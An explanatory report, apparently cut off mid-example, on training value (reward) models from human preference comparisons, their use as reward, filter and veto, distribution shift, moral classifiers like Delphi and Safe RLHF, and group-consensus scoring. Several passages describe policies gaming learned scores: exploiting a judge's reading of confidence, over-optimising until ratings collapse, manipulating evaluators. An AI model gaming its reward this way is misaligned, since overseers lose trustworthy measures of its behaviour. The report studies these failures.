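# Learning a model of human values from preference comparisons, and how it fails outside its training data

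## What a value model is and where its score is used

A value model is a neural network that takes an option, usually a piece of text, and returns a number estimating how good or acceptable people would judge it to be. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called the rater, chose the better of two options. AI companies use value models to shape how chatbots and other systems behave where nobody can write down a test for the right answer. The technical name for a value model is usually "reward model", and the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

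Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father, who has dementia, asks every evening when his wife will be home. She died two years ago, and the son wants to know whether it is wrong to say she is out shopping. Reply A says in two sentences that lying is wrong and that he owes his father the truth every time. Reply B points out that each time the father is told of the death, he hears it as if for the first time. It suggests asking the father to talk about her, and adds that many carers tell this small lie and need not feel ashamed of it.

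A rater reads two replies to a question, A and B, and picks B. The question, both replies, and the choice make up one comparison. After developers fit a value model to many thousands of comparisons, it might give reply A a score of 0.4 and reply B a score of 1.9. The scores have no unit, and only the gap between them is meaningful, so adding ten to both would change nothing. Most of this work assumes that scores relate to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, under which a gap of 1.5 means that a rater would pick B about 82% of the time.

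Real comparisons are often more mundane. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions change. The rater may have preferred it for its accuracy, its completeness or its warning, and the choice alone does not show which. Researchers who want to test moral judgement have to build pairs for that purpose. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) builds them from Moral Stories, a collection in which each item describes a situation, a person's intention, and a moral and an immoral course of action, each with its consequence. The moral one should score higher.

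Developers collect people's choices between replies because picking the better reply is easier than writing it. Most people can tell which of two replies to a grieving family is kinder, even if they couldn't have written the kinder one themselves. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes preferences as what developers fall back on when there is no right answer to check against.

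### What the score steers and what it stands for

The policy is the AI system whose behaviour the score steers. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible replies y to a prompt x. The reference policy is the same system before developers optimise it against the score. It is usually a language model that they have already trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

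The true value is what the learned score is meant to measure. Nobody can observe the true value directly, and people disagree about what it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise, and says the dominant remedy, defining values through preferences, has technical and philosophical problems of its own. When raters disagree, the score also reflects a decision about how to combine their views, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats as central to the subject. According to the same survey, the learned score matters only insofar as optimising against it yields a policy that people would judge well.

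A value model is sometimes meant to estimate how acceptable an option is to everyone concerned, as a group. This report calls such a model a "harmony model". The term has no settled technical meaning, and it is unrelated to the "harmonium", Paul Smolensky's 1986 name for what is now called a restricted Boltzmann machine.

The value model is even more easily confused with the "value function" of reinforcement learning, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Halfway through reply B, a chatbot's value function uses the prompt and the words written so far to estimate the score that the finished reply will get, whereas the value model supplies that score. 1Cademy's course page *Architecture and Function of the RLHF Value Model* uses "value model" for the predictor and describes it as learning from the reward model's scores. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human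 Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complain more generally that "value" means a numerical estimate in one half of this literature and a moral principle in the other. Some newer training methods don't use a value function. GRPO, for example, compares several replies to the same prompt with one another.

### Three uses of the score

The first use is as a training reward. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the value model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Over many rounds this changes how the system behaves on every prompt, including prompts that nobody tried during training. Because the learned score is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which the policy π should make as large as possible:

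average score r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is computed by dividing each possible reply's new probability by its old one, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging the results with the new probabilities as weights. The result is in nats.

Suppose, unrealistically, that replies A and B are the only two the chatbot can give, and that the reference policy gives each half the time. If training moves it to 90% B, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With the scores from above and τ = 1, the trade-off looks like this:

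| Share of reply B | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Score minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 82% | 1.63 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.21 |

The best policy under this objective still gives reply A about 18% of the time. This matches the raters' odds because the reference policy starts with even odds and τ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the penalty has little effect and the best policy almost always gives B. The divergence is also large when training makes a rare reply common. If the reference policy wrote a reply once in a hundred times and the trained policy always writes it, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

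The score can also be used to choose among drafts without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n, the policy writes n drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This is still a form of optimisation. With four drafts in the toy example, the system keeps reply A only if all four are A, so the user sees B 15 times in 16. This moves the distribution of replies users see 0.46 nats from the reference policy.

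Developers also use this kind of selection to prepare training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the company's first open-weight language model, describes sampling several answers to each long-document task and keeping the highest-scoring one only if it met a threshold. The selection works the same way, although for open-ended tasks the score came from a language model applying a written rubric, not from a model fitted to comparisons.

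That threshold is an example of the remaining use, as a filter or veto. A veto can also apply during training. In its professional-work tasks, Reflection AI ran a separate "integrity judge" to detect credit the policy had earned through shortcuts or by manipulating the evaluator. Any reply it caught received zero reward, regardless of its other scores. In conversational training, the company multiplied the main score by the outputs of two graders, one for padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and one for withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals.

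A veto depends on a score's absolute level, while training and best-of-n depend only on the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. Comparisons give information about those differences but not about the level, because adding the same amount to every score fits the comparisons equally well. A rule such as "block anything under 0.5" therefore means nothing until someone has checked the cut-off against separate human judgements. Reflection AI did something similar with its two graders, setting their weights from their measured precision against human labels.

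### How the cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Value models are subject to three kinds, which need different remedies.

The simplest kind of departure from the training data is a new situation. The raters and their standards stay the same, but the subject is unfamiliar, as when a value model trained on comparisons of family advice has to score advice on rationing ventilators. Length alone can make an input unfamiliar. Reflection AI found that language-model judges became less reliable as inputs grew longer, and for some of its long-document training it turned to questions whose answers a database query could verify.

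Human standards can also change, which changes the right scores even when the options stay the same. Lambert lists drift during and after labelling as one way real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to treat preferences as changing over time, and add that AI systems increasingly help form what people value. Reflection AI collected fresh ratings every two weeks and found that "coverage", whether a reply dealt with every part of the request, initially weighed most in raters' overall judgements, but "focus" later gained weight relative to coverage. By then the raters were reading replies from stronger versions of the model, so the finding doesn't separate a change in what raters wanted from the change in the replies.

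The policy itself causes the third kind of shift. Training against a score changes what the policy writes, so the value model soon has to score replies unlike those in its comparisons, even if the users, their questions and their standards stay the same. Training favours replies that score high, including those that score high by mistake, so the new replies are not a random sample of unfamiliar text. A scoring error that would be harmless in one reply out of ten thousand can then affect many of the policy's replies.

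Reflection AI ran into this more than once. For factual questions, it tried a five-level reward that ranked confident correct answers above hedged correct ones, and hedged errors above confident errors. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy came to exploit that, so the company switched to three levels: correct, abstained and wrong. The problem was worse with its first recipe for conversational training, where ratings on a held-out evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the company's value model. Over-optimisation is the general name for pushing a learned score up so far that the true value stops rising or starts to fall.

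### From control problems to current practice

Much of the method predates chatbots. The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and reinforcement learning developed in control theory and games, where the reward was a known function. Lambert and colleagues place the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues near the start of the modern approach. That work used people's judgements of an agent's behaviour in place of a reward function that would have been hard to write. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019 by asking people to choose among four completions, and researchers later asked people to compare pairs of summaries instead.

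Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for general assistants. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on demonstrations, fitted a value model to comparisons, and then optimised the policy against that model. It instructed raters to rank replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. For its helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. ChatGPT and Claude both came out of this line of work.

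By 2026 the value model is one of several sources of reward in post-training, the phase that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much coding, developers prefer to use that check as the reward. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. They put RLHF last because they consider its preference reward the most vulnerable to gaming and want to train the policy on it as briefly as possible. They say that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full controlled tests. During the RLHF stage, the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, though the original developer's own version of the same base model reached 60.3%.

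The classic value model design replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a number, then fits the model to comparisons. A newer design, called a generative value model or generative judge, writes an assessment that ends in a verdict, which the training system converts into a number. *RRC* (2026) trains both designs on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled preferences with people's written explanations of their judgements. The generative version also learns from those explanations.

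Reflection AI used a generative judge for its conversational training and calibrated it to human ratings collected every two weeks. The judge compares each new reply with a fixed "anchor" reply to the same prompt on nine attributes, such as correctness, clarity and tone. It returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which are converted to a score between 0 and 1. Scoring replies one at a time worked worse because the scores fell within about a quarter of the range. The judge also tended to favour long replies, so the company subtracted a penalty for length. A separate judge, calibrated to the same kind of human data and used only for evaluation, predicted that the finished model would beat a rival, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, close to the 56.3% found by human raters. This result covers only one rival and the kind of open-ended conversation for which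 the company had tuned the judge.

It is hard to tell how closely the largest companies follow these recipes. Lambert points out that industrial RLHF is mostly closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

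## Using one number as a moral signal

An ordinary value model's score mixes moral judgement with everything else that raters like in a reply, such as accuracy and a pleasant tone. Some researchers have instead trained a separate score for the ethical part of a system's objective. Their designs differ in what people labelled and in how they use the score, which can serve as a reward, a limit on average harm, or a veto on particular actions.

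The simplest approach is to use the moral score as the agent's whole objective. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked people to rate short descriptions of actions. An agent then made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn at random out of 50, and received the chosen action's rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. Agents that measured the similarity between actions more as people do chose fewer actions that people had rated as bad, and generalised better to actions they had not tried. However, the task had no competing goal, so the agent never had to choose between acting well and achieving something else.

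### A classifier that bars actions in text games

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "open door" and earns points for solving puzzles. The points often have little to do with ethics. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) annotated 25 games by the 1980s company Infocom and found that 17.2% of the point-earning moves in expert walkthroughs were immoral. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard.

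The project used two sets of labels. In the games, student annotators worked through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every morally significant event with a severity from 1 to 3. The researchers used these labels mainly to measure how agents behaved, but also steered some agents with them to see what a perfect classifier could achieve. For the other steered agents, the score came from RoBERTa-large, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on ETHICS, a collection of short everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong. The ETHICS raters judged single actions and did not compare one action with another.

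The agent used a language model to propose commands and a second network to give each one a Q-value, an estimate of the points it would eventually bring. The program turned each command into a sentence beginning with "I" and passed it to the classifier. If the immorality score was above a fixed threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value. Ten was so large compared with the points at stake that the subtraction effectively ruled out the command.

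Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a gentler method, in which the agent lost half a point of reward for each immoral action. They ran both methods with the classifier and with perfect labels from the annotated games. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the harm an agent did to others in an episode.

| Source of the moral signal | How it entered | Immorality | Share of game completed |
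| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels | Reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels | Veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier's veto cut immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) The same veto with perfect labels cut it by 96%, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions. Also, its only input was the command, and "I take the lantern" doesn't show whose lantern it is. The main advantage of a reward penalty is that it can, in principle, take account of what happened after the action.

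The threshold also helped. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the classifier's raw score, immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, because small errors in the score then affected every command.

The veto barely reduced these agents' performance, but they got through less than 4% of a game. Expert walkthroughs, which finish the games and take few unnecessary immoral actions, still have an immorality of 14.12. A stronger agent would eventually reach puzzles it could solve only by doing something the classifier flags, and the veto would then lower its score.

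### Delphi and its changes of verdict

Delphi was an attempt to predict people's moral judgement of almost any everyday situation, a broader task than that of the classifier in the text games. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and a public demonstration that drew over four million queries. A revised account appeared in a journal as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

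The training data consist of 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets, mostly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Each item pairs a situation with a verdict. Delphi outputs a class (positive, negative, or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude", so it isn't strictly a value model, but its output can be used in the same way. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose the most morally positive candidate sentences from a story generator. People rated these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than stories from the strongest alternatives, with no loss in writing quality.

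Delphi's verdicts matched crowdworkers' in 92.8% of held-out cases from the same data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both without examples. Delphi also handled many changes of context. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

Other changes of wording also affected Delphi's judgments. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall and 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate dropped to 0.2%. They suggest that the original wording describes the world as it is and the new wording how it ought to be. That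 may well be the reason, but a developer using Delphi to steer another system would still get different moral signals depending on a word most people would hardly notice.

Delphi classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative. People's moral judgements also shift with wording, but few people would change their minds about genocide because of such a small difference. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers on its difficulty with unlawful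 acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

The developers tried to fix Delphi in two ways. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on 78,131 queries from the public demonstration and added them to the training data, which reduced errors on human rights to 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should". They also built a hybrid system that runs Delphi on an event, its paraphrases and its parts, then adds verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill". Some of these verdicts contradict one another, so the system looks for the set that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. The hybrid system improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

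Neither repair answers the objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper. Even if the model fits its data perfectly and generalises well, we should expect its answers only to resemble a poll of the people who supplied the judgements. The answers also depend on who those people are. Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what certain people think. They say it isn't ready to serve as an authority on what anyone should do, but it has that role whenever another system acts on its verdicts.

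### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

Somebody has to choose the weight of a penalty or the threshold for a veto. Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Raters compared each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted one value model to the helpfulness comparisons and a separate "cost model" to the judgements about harm.

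The safe and unsafe labels supplied the absolute level that comparisons leave open, so the researchers could place zero on the harm scale at the boundary between safe and unsafe. They could then state the aim as a constrained problem:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ 0

To keep the policy's average harm within a limit, the training algorithm maximises average helpfulness − λ × average harm. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. The algorithm raises λ while average harm is above the limit. Once the average is below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ, and helpfulness counts for relatively more.

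Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this method on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. On their test prompts, the share of replies that human evaluators found harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. The result supports having people label helpfulness and harm separately. The method doesn't guarantee that any single reply is safe, because the limit applies to the average, and many very safe replies can offset a dangerous one. The average is also computed from learned scores, so if the cost model misses some kind of harm, λ won't rise in response to it.

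### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) apply RLHF to self-driving cars. Their component is meant to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and it chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They tested it only on 200 invented scenarios, each coded as a list of 40 numbers, and never in a driving simulator or on a road.

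Two college-level raters with no training in ethics chose the more ethically appropriate outcome from each pair. A value model fitted to their choices had 70% of the weight in the reward, and hand-written safety terms had the other 30%. The researchers also defined a penalty of −100 for deliberately swerving into a pedestrian, which would work much like a veto, but left it off by default.

The trained policy chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When a policy was trained directly on a reward built into the environment instead of human comparisons, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That peak comes from a training curve, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

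Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the model faithfully learned this from them. The evidence for this is thin. Across all 200 scenarios, the policy sometimes swerved right but never left, even though left was correct in half of them. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain this difference, whereas a training failure easily could. One of the paper's figures shows the learned score levelling off while true performance keeps falling. The caption attributes this to overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. With two raters and no record of how often they agreed, it is impossible to tell whether their choices reflected a moral view or noise.

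The experiment also included a second ethical standard, loosely based on Kant, under which staying on course was always right. The policy learned it easily, but a program that ignored its input would have done equally well, so the researchers rightly treat this result as a check on their software.

### Reward, constraint and veto on the same case

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant who is two months behind with the rent. The chatbot has three possible replies. It can write a threat to change the locks on Friday, it can write a firm letter offering a payment plan, or it can decline to write anything and refer the landlord to a lawyer. Assume that these are the correct scores:

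| Reply | Usefulness to the landlord | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 10 | 5 |
| Payment plan | 6 | 2 |
| Referral | 2 | 0 |

If the reward is usefulness minus harm, and harm has a weight of 1, the system picks the reply with the highest reward. The threat scores 5, the plan 4 and the referral 2, so the system sends the threat. With a weight of 1.5, it would send the plan.

If we reject any reply with a harm score above 3, this removes the threat, and the plan is the more useful of the two remaining replies.

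If a constraint like the one in Safe RLHF limits average harm to 3, the best policy sends the threat a third of the time and the plan two thirds of the time. Average harm is then exactly 3 and average usefulness is 7.33. The weight λ on harm that produces this mixture is 1.33, which gives the threat and the plan the same score of 3.33, so mixing them doesn't lower the policy's score. A limit on average harm is therefore the wrong kind of rule for a developer who thinks nobody should ever receive the threat.

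The next table shows what happens when the harm score is wrong for one reply.

| Harm scores | Reward | Constraint on the average | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | Threat | Threat 33%, plan 67% | Plan |
| Threat scored 2 instead of 5 | Threat | Threat 100% | Threat |
| Threat scored 7 instead of 5 | Plan | Threat 20%, plan 80% | Plan |
| Plan scored 4 instead of 2 | Threat | Threat 60%, referral 40% | Referral |

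When the score misses most of the harm in the threat, neither the veto nor the constraint protects the tenant. The veto tolerates smaller errors because it bars the threat at any score above 3, but at 2.9 it lets the threat through every time. The reward rule has no such cutoff on the score, but a small error can still change its choice when two replies are nearly tied, as the threat and the plan are here.

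In the last row, the threat is judged correctly, but overrating the harm in the payment plan nearly doubles the constrained policy's use of the threat. The plan no longer seems to offer usefulness at little harm, so the mixture that scores best combines the most useful reply with the most harmless one. The veto makes a safer mistake and sends every landlord to a lawyer, though a real system that did this often would refuse many reasonable requests.

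### The argument for a single number

All of these designs assume that a number can represent the moral considerations it is supposed to represent. There is a well-known argument for this, drawn from economics and decision theory:

1. What people prefer reveals what they value.
2. If a person's preferences are coherent, a utility function represents them. It gives each option a number, and the preferred option always has the higher one.
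3. An AI system should make that utility, or its average when outcomes are uncertain, as large as possible.

If all three are true, the task is to learn the function and maximise it. The argument covers only one person, and combining several people's utilities requires further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to every step.

#### Do preferences reveal values?

A preference is only an ordering of two options. The same word can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better overall, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that these can differ. In its example, most users say in a survey that they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether the model should be allowed to generate the stories, which depends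 partly on the copyright holders' claims. The paper suggests that the copyright holders might be given a veto, however large the majority against them.

People also choose badly, through haste or bias, and their choices don't show which ones were mistakes. The paper cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues a goal competently and a person who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything wrong. Looking for the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out the absurd second explanation.

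The best response is to ask people a better question. Safe RLHF asked raters which reply was less harmful rather than which they liked. The paper itself accepts that raters in RLHF mostly judge replies against a standard, such as truthfulness, and that their preferences are evidence about that standard. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that answers to a well-chosen question tell us something about values. Relying on a well-chosen question also gives a good deal of moral influence to whoever writes it.

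#### Do coherent preferences have a utility representation?

This step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes that a person can rank any two options, including gambles (completeness), and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). Preferences must also vary smoothly with probabilities (continuity), and mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not change which one the person prefers (independence).

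Given these conditions, one can build the function as follows. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, the person chooses between having it for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the two.

Critics accept the theorem but question whether people's preferences meet its conditions, or should. Completeness is the least defensible of these conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, which completeness rules out. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher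 salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but it may well not.

No single number can describe her position. If neither option is better, their utilities must be equal, say 5 and 5. The higher salary then raises the second to 5.1, so the function ranks moving higher, even though she still doesn't prefer it. A value model has the same problem. If people in her position are forced to choose and split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives both options the same score, just as it would if everyone thought them equally good. The paper also cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in practice.

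The standard defence of completeness is that a person with such gaps can be exploited through what philosophers call a money pump. Let A be staying in the democracy, A+ be staying with a little extra money, and B be moving abroad. She starts with A+. She has no preference between A+ and B, so she may agree to swap. She has no preference between B and A either, so she may swap again. She now has A, which is worse than what she started with.

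She can escape the money pump by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, a simple rule the paper takes from Thornley and Petersen. After giving up A+, she refuses A. This makes her choices depend on her past, and defenders of completeness can object that a rational person should look only at the options still open. The paper sides with those who think it is rational to remember what you gave up. The money pump by itself doesn't seem to show that she must rank democracy against security.

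A more practical argument is that a chatbot has to say something, so some ranking of answers is unavoidable. If she asks it whether to emigrate, a value model can give a high score to an answer that sets out what she would gain and lose and leaves the decision to her, without judging which country is better for her. The model then only has to compare answers, which may be easy even when the options they describe are incomparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related concession about narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. It also grants that a compact function is useful in new situations, where a long list of past comparisons offers little guidance. The argument is weaker for a system that acts on its own over a long period, because its actions may settle the question before the person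 does.

#### Should an AI system maximise it?

Utility theory explains how to pursue preferences but not which ones deserve to be pursued. If most raters miss an antisemitic trope, maximising their approval gives a system no incentive to avoid it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that what is right often depends on the role of the person acting. We expect parents to favour their own children, but we would object if a teacher did so when marking exams. A score fitted to judgements about one role can therefore mislead when applied to another. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good general assistant, for instance, would respect a user's right to make hard choices and refuse to help harm others, whatever the user preferred.

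Developers can try to meet this objection by including the role in the model's input, so that the same reply can score differently when it comes from a tutor than when it comes from a colleague. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this as an intermediate solution, but warns that a system that adds up its rewards across many situations has an incentive to bring about the easy ones, perhaps by persuading users to make simpler requests. That worry applies to a system that plans across situations, and much less to a chatbot whose developers score one reply at a time.

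The paper makes a similar criticism of rewards that are added up step by step. Such rewards can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier. A value model that reads the whole conversation avoids much of this problem, unless the promise was made before the conversation began.

A defender of learned scores can also give up strict maximisation. The paper mentions two ways of handling several values without adding them all together, which are to give some values absolute priority over others or to keep some within limits while maximising the rest. Safe RLHF takes the second approach. It scores harm and helpfulness separately, and the weight given to harm depends on the limit. But the harm score is still a single number, so somebody has to decide how an insult compares with a false claim about a medicine. Raters make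 that decision, without having to explain it, when they mark one such reply as more harmful than the other.

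## Scoring what a whole group can accept

The methods described so far treat raters' judgements as if they came from one person. A harmony model can't, because its score must account for people who want different things. One way to build one is to predict each person's reaction separately and then combine the predictions by an explicit rule. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did this for short statements on political questions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

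### Predicting each person's agreement

Suppose a group has to answer the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The system works as follows:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model reads the question and all the opinions, and drafts 16 statements the group might endorse.
3. A value model reads the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and predicts how far that member would agree. It does this for every member and every draft.
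4. A social welfare function, which is a formula from economics, turns the members' predicted scores for a draft into one number for the group.
5. The system shows the group the draft with the highest number.

Unlike an ordinary value model, the one in step 3 takes the member's opinion as an input. To train it, Bakker and colleagues asked each participant to rate six statements per question on a seven-point agreement scale, which gives up to 15 comparisons. They left out ties and people whose repeated ratings were inconsistent. The network learns how opinions relate to agreement, so it can predict agreement for a newcomer who has written down an opinion.

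For step 4 they used the isoelastic family of welfare functions. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores, the group's number is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0 this is the plain average, the utilitarian rule. The formula breaks down at α = 1, where the nth root of the product of the scores takes its place (the Nash rule). As α grows towards infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group, so only the worst-off person counts.

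Here are three people's predicted scores for two statements:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carl | Average (α = 0) | Nash (α = 1) | Worst-off (α = ∞) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the limit everywhere | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.00 | 4.38 | 2 |
| Lower it only near schools | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.64 | 4 |

The average favours lowering the limit everywhere, while the other two rules favour lowering it only near schools. The favoured option changes at an α of about 0.6, and we can't tell from the predictions which side of 0.6 is right.

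Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that one person's scores are comparable with another's. The comparisons don't establish this, because they don't determine the level of each person's scores. If we added 4 to both of Carl's scores, the averages would both rise by 1.33 and keep their order. But the lowest scores would become 6 and 5, and the worst-off rule would switch to lowering the limit everywhere. The network shares its parameters across people, which may keep their levels roughly comparable, but the training objective doesn't require it.

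### What the experiments found

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in groups of four or five. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without fine-tuning. Much of that gain came from fine-tuning the model on statements that people had rated as well written. In a regression on agreement ratings, the coefficient was 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.12 for using the group score to choose among 16 drafts.

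In about half the rounds, members started out on opposite sides of the question. In 40.8% of those rounds, at least one of the system's statements got everyone to agree at least somewhat. When participants also rated one another's opinions, they preferred the system's best statement to the best human opinion 65% of the time. This comparison was rather easy for the system, since people had written their opinions to express their own views, not to find agreement.

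A better test left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, while their ratings of the writing hardly differed. The system was therefore responding to the particular group and not just writing things that most people like. It also did about as well against the other models on topics absent from its training data, although its win rate against the best human opinion fell to 59.5%. The participants in that test, however, still came from the same British crowdsourcing population.

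The choice of welfare function did not reliably change either the average or the lowest agreement in a group. Bakker and colleagues point out that the statements chosen by the average already did well with dissenters. Another reason might be that different people's scores have no common level. The study gives no evidence that raising α improves the result for the worst-off person.

In an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random, two of three people were mostly content with current speed limits, and the third wanted lower ones because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. The resulting statement called the limits appropriate and recommended teaching drivers about pollution. It included some of the dissenter's reasons but not her conclusion. Bakker and colleagues warn that people could present such a statement as the unanimous view of a group.

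Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They added a round in which group members criticise the first statement and the system revises it, and they again trained the system to maximise the group's approval. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

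Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. A system optimized only for approval of a text is not directly rewarded for doing this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models perform such tasks.

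### Pooling people who disagree

Most value models receive no information about the rater. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one scoring function to them. This still combines the raters' views, but by a rule that nobody chose.

Imagine a block of flats where an AI system chooses between two proposals. Proposal A switches the lift off at weekends and saves every household a little money. Proposal B keeps it running. Most residents can manage the stairs, but 40% can't. Suppose we could measure how good each outcome is for each group on a scale from 0 to 10:

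| Residents | Share | A: lift off | B: lift on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can use the stairs | 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Can't use the stairs | 40% | 1 | 9 |
| Average welfare | | 4.6 | 7.2 |

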